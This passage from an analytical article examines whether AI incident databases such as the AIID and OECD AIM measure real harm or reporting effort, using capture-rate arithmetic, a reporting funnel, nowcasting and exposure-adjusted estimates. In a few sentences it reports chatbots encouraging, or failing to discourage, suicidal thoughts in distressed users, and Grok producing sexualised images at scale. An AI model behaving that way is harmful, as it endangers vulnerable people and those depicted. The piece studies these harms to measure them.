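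This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used for the final score, and for some taxonomies a single incident changes the score by 10 percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because the reviewers settled the labels through discussion, which removes some individual mistakes. A model as good as one reviewer should therefore agree with the settled labels more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other. For severity, matching the human reviewers is also a low standard.

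The share of incidents classed as high-risk under the AI Act was 35% in the earlier version of the tracker and is 26% on the MIT AI Risk Repository's current page, while the share classed as "unacceptable" went from 3% to 5%. New incidents could have caused these changes, but so could using a different model or different instructions to classify them. The team plans a larger test with some incidents held back for checking, and will then reclassify the whole database, which could change the trends for past years.

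## Do the figures track harm, or what gets reported?

The AIID's totals rise when AI does more harm, but also when journalists report more of it or editors search harder for incidents. Harm has probably grown, but nobody has shown that it grew by the percentages in the AI Index.

The problem can be written as a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × capture rate

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that any raw count of incidents mixes three factors. Two of these are exposure, such as the miles that driverless cars cover, and the capture rate, which is the share of real harmful events that end up in the database.

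Suppose people use a system 2 million times in a year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and a database records 10% of the 2,000 harmful events, or 200 incidents. The next year it records 310, a rise of 55%, the same as the AI Index's latest figure. The table shows four ways this could happen, all with invented numbers.

| What changed | Uses | Harms per 1,000 uses | Harmful events | Capture rate | Incidents |
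|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2.0 million | 1.00 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More use | 3.1 million | 1.00 | 3,100 | 10% | 310 |
| A more dangerous system | 2.0 million | 1.55 | 3,100 | 10% | 310 |
| Better capture | 2.0 million | 1.00 | 2,000 | 15.5% | 310 |
| Much more use of a safer system | 6.2 million | 0.50 | 3,100 | 10% | 310 |

Better capture raises the count without any increase in harm. In the last row, each use is half as dangerous as before, but the count still rises by 55%.

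### Six stages between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six stages:

1. **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises that AI played a part.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
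5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

The capture rate in the formula is the result of all six stages, and not only of the fifth.

A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily gets into the database if it goes viral and the company apologises. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country will probably never be recorded, because each applicant sees only a refusal, no single victim can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern. Discrimination cases that reach court and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet fall somewhere in between.

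Small differences at each stage compound into large ones. For example, two kinds of harm might each have 1,000 events. If 80% of the first kind pass each of the six stages, about 262 become records (1,000 × 0.8⁶). If 50% of the second kind pass each stage, about 16 do (1,000 × 0.5⁶). The first kind would then make up 94% of the records but half of the events.

The funnel therefore distorts both the totals and the shares by type of harm, country or sector. For example, only one incident in the MIT tracker caused more than negligible direct environmental damage, but slow, diffuse damage tends to drop out at the first two stages.

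Changes in pass rates can also distort trends. If the 50% pass rate in the example rose to just under 54% at every stage, records of the second kind of harm would increase by 55% even if the number of events stayed the same. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, which surely differ from stage to stage.

### What editors look for

The fifth stage depends on a fairly small group of people. When the AIID held 1,460 incidents, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit an article when they happen to read about an incident. Some also use keyword alerts, searches and machine translation.

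A deliberate search can increase the number of incidents recorded for a country, as it did for Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted Atherton to read the local press more closely, then search earlier coverage for incidents that foreign media had missed. Of the 148 incident IDs that editors added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, and most of those involve fake or manipulated videos about politics.

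These 15 records are a tenth of the batch. Atherton put 25 of the 148 under political and civic influence operations, and 14 of those are from Kosovo, so one editor's curiosity about the country more than doubled the category. Six of the 15 also have incident dates in 2025, so they raise that year's total, which the AI Index had already published.

Atherton's warning against treating such clusters as frequencies also applies to the driverless-car incidents and older chatbot cases in the batch. The Kosovo incidents are real even though they came from a search. They suggest that similar searches elsewhere would find many more, and that the database captures only a small share of incidents reported outside the English-speaking press.

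Editors have also been adding records faster. The AI Incident Database blog reported just over 60 new incidents for June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. The later batch that included Kosovo averaged 49 a month.

Money and staff presumably affect this pace, but there is little evidence on how much. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) began a series of posts on the database's funding needs, but no public figures seem to relate its budget or staff hours to the number of records added. The project recruited its founding staff in 2022 and announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute in February 2024. A researcher could compare monthly additions before and after each change, but ChatGPT's release between the two complicates the comparison because it increased both the use of AI and the coverage of it.

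### How late the reports arrive

The press reports some events long after they happen, so the data for the most recent period is incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of this lag, measured from the incident date to the publication of the first report.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated the reporting lag for two kinds of incident. For autonomous vehicles, the mean was 170 days, but their fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports pull up the mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days.

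They then used a method from epidemiology called nowcasting, which scales up recent counts to allow for reports still to come. For example, if half of all incidents are normally reported within a month, last month's count should be roughly doubled. For deepfakes, they multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

This corrects for late news coverage but probably not for late data entry. A median lag of one day is plausible only if the lag is measured to the date an article appears, and editors may add the record much later. One of the Kosovo videos dates from August 2025 but entered the database at least eight months later. Nowcasting from publication dates would not have predicted the 21% rise in the 2023 total between two editions of the AI Index. A researcher could measure the editors' delay by comparing dated exports of the database.

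### The case that the rise is partly real

Exposure to AI has grown. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Total harm from ChatGPT would have stayed flat only if the average risk per user fell by more than 80%. Deepfake tools have also become better and easier to obtain, as Booth noted, which makes some once-rare harms easier to cause.

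Mengesha and colleagues also estimated one kind of harm largely without news reports. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. They combined estimates of how many Americans used chatbots with figures from OpenAI, which had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had tested how often its models responded badly.

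By this estimate, the number of such conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore grew by about 70%, even though the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

The direction of the change is more believable than the numbers. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the real share of bad responses was probably lower. The researchers also applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and they used the 0.15% from October 2025 for both years, so the tripling reflects only the growth in users. Still, the example shows how a safer product can do more harm in total when more people use it.

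The AIID's records on the same question rose much faster, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual cases, while three were safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem.

### Does a second database settle it?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports the upward trend by citing a similarly sharp increase in the OECD's monitor, OECD AIM. AIM averaged 326 incidents a month, while the AIID recorded 362 in a year, so AIM was recording incidents about 11 times as fast.

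The AIID's staffing and searches cannot have caused the similar rise in AIM, which collects news automatically. But growing media interest in AI would raise both counts, because both databases depend mainly on news.

AIM may be even more sensitive to media interest than the AIID. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can be counted as several incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbots and self-harm and found eight records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

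In the AI Index's survey of business leaders, which doesn't depend on news coverage, the share of organisations with incidents did not grow, but affected organisations reported more incidents each. A survey of companies would miss most scams and deepfakes aimed at the public.

Atherton accepts that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise, but also told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people harmed. These claims are compatible, because a database can miss most of the harm every year and still overstate how fast harm is growing if the share it misses is shrinking.

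### Attempts to correct the count

Much of the criticism of raw counts comes from people close to the database. Its founder, McGregor, co-wrote three papers that try to separate exposure, risk and reporting.

Driverless cars offer the best test of whether the figures track harm, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20.

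In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AIID recorded slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a burst of media coverage. That increase could easily be chance, but the drop in Cruise's collisions is not visible in the AIID counts.

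The comparison is a little unfair to the AIID, whose sample includes Tesla driver-assistance crashes and events outside California. The sample also has no more than four incidents in any month, so random variation alone would keep the correlation low. Even so, anyone relying on the AIID would have missed the drop in Cruise's collisions.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate fell, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). If the true rate had not changed, a decline at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles from only one.

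Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven. As a substitute, the researchers added up the stars for eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star. They gave older stars less weight. To account for media attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake".

An increase of one standard deviation in search interest was associated with 88% more incidents, a large effect but not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.12). Searches are also an imperfect control because real incidents cause them. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, the harm itself prompted searches, so adjusting for searches could remove some of the real harm from the estimate as well as the effect of hype.

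The exposure measure has an even greater influence on the result. From February to September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period of the analysis. After adjustment, the risk was close to its long-run average, because the tools' GitHub stars had multiplied too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the star count had simply grown faster. Stars are a weak measure of exposure, since someone who makes fake nudes with a phone app may never visit GitHub. The researchers concluded that statistical models were not enough and that experts who know how each technology is used should interpret the data.

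*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, tried a broader correction. Its incident index combines lawsuits, safety disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and AIID records on generative AI. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%. The ratio of AIID incidents to business spending fell by 91.3%.

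Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. The fall still appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried after leaving out one or two data series. But recorded incidents divided by exposure equals harm per unit of exposure multiplied by the capture rate, and either could have fallen. The researchers themselves suspect that underreporting is growing as individual failures become too routine to make the news.

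If harm per dollar had stayed the same, the AIID's capture rate would have had to fall by 91% in two years to produce the 8.7% figure. That seems unlikely, so some fall in harm per dollar is plausible. But business spending is a poor measure of exposure to deepfakes and scams, because people can create them with free tools. The analysis also has only three yearly data points.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid relying on the unknown capture rate by looking only at changes between two periods. If a database captures 10% of events in both periods, its count grows at the same rate as the harm. This method is sound when the capture rate is stable, but the Kosovo search and the faster pace of additions give reason to doubt that the AIID's rate is stable.

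Their method also had trouble with deliberate abuse, which accounts for much of the AIID's recent growth. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how many attempts they make, and failed attempts go unreported. For harms that are very common or very private, they recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident counts. Booth cites one estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, far more than editors could record one by one.
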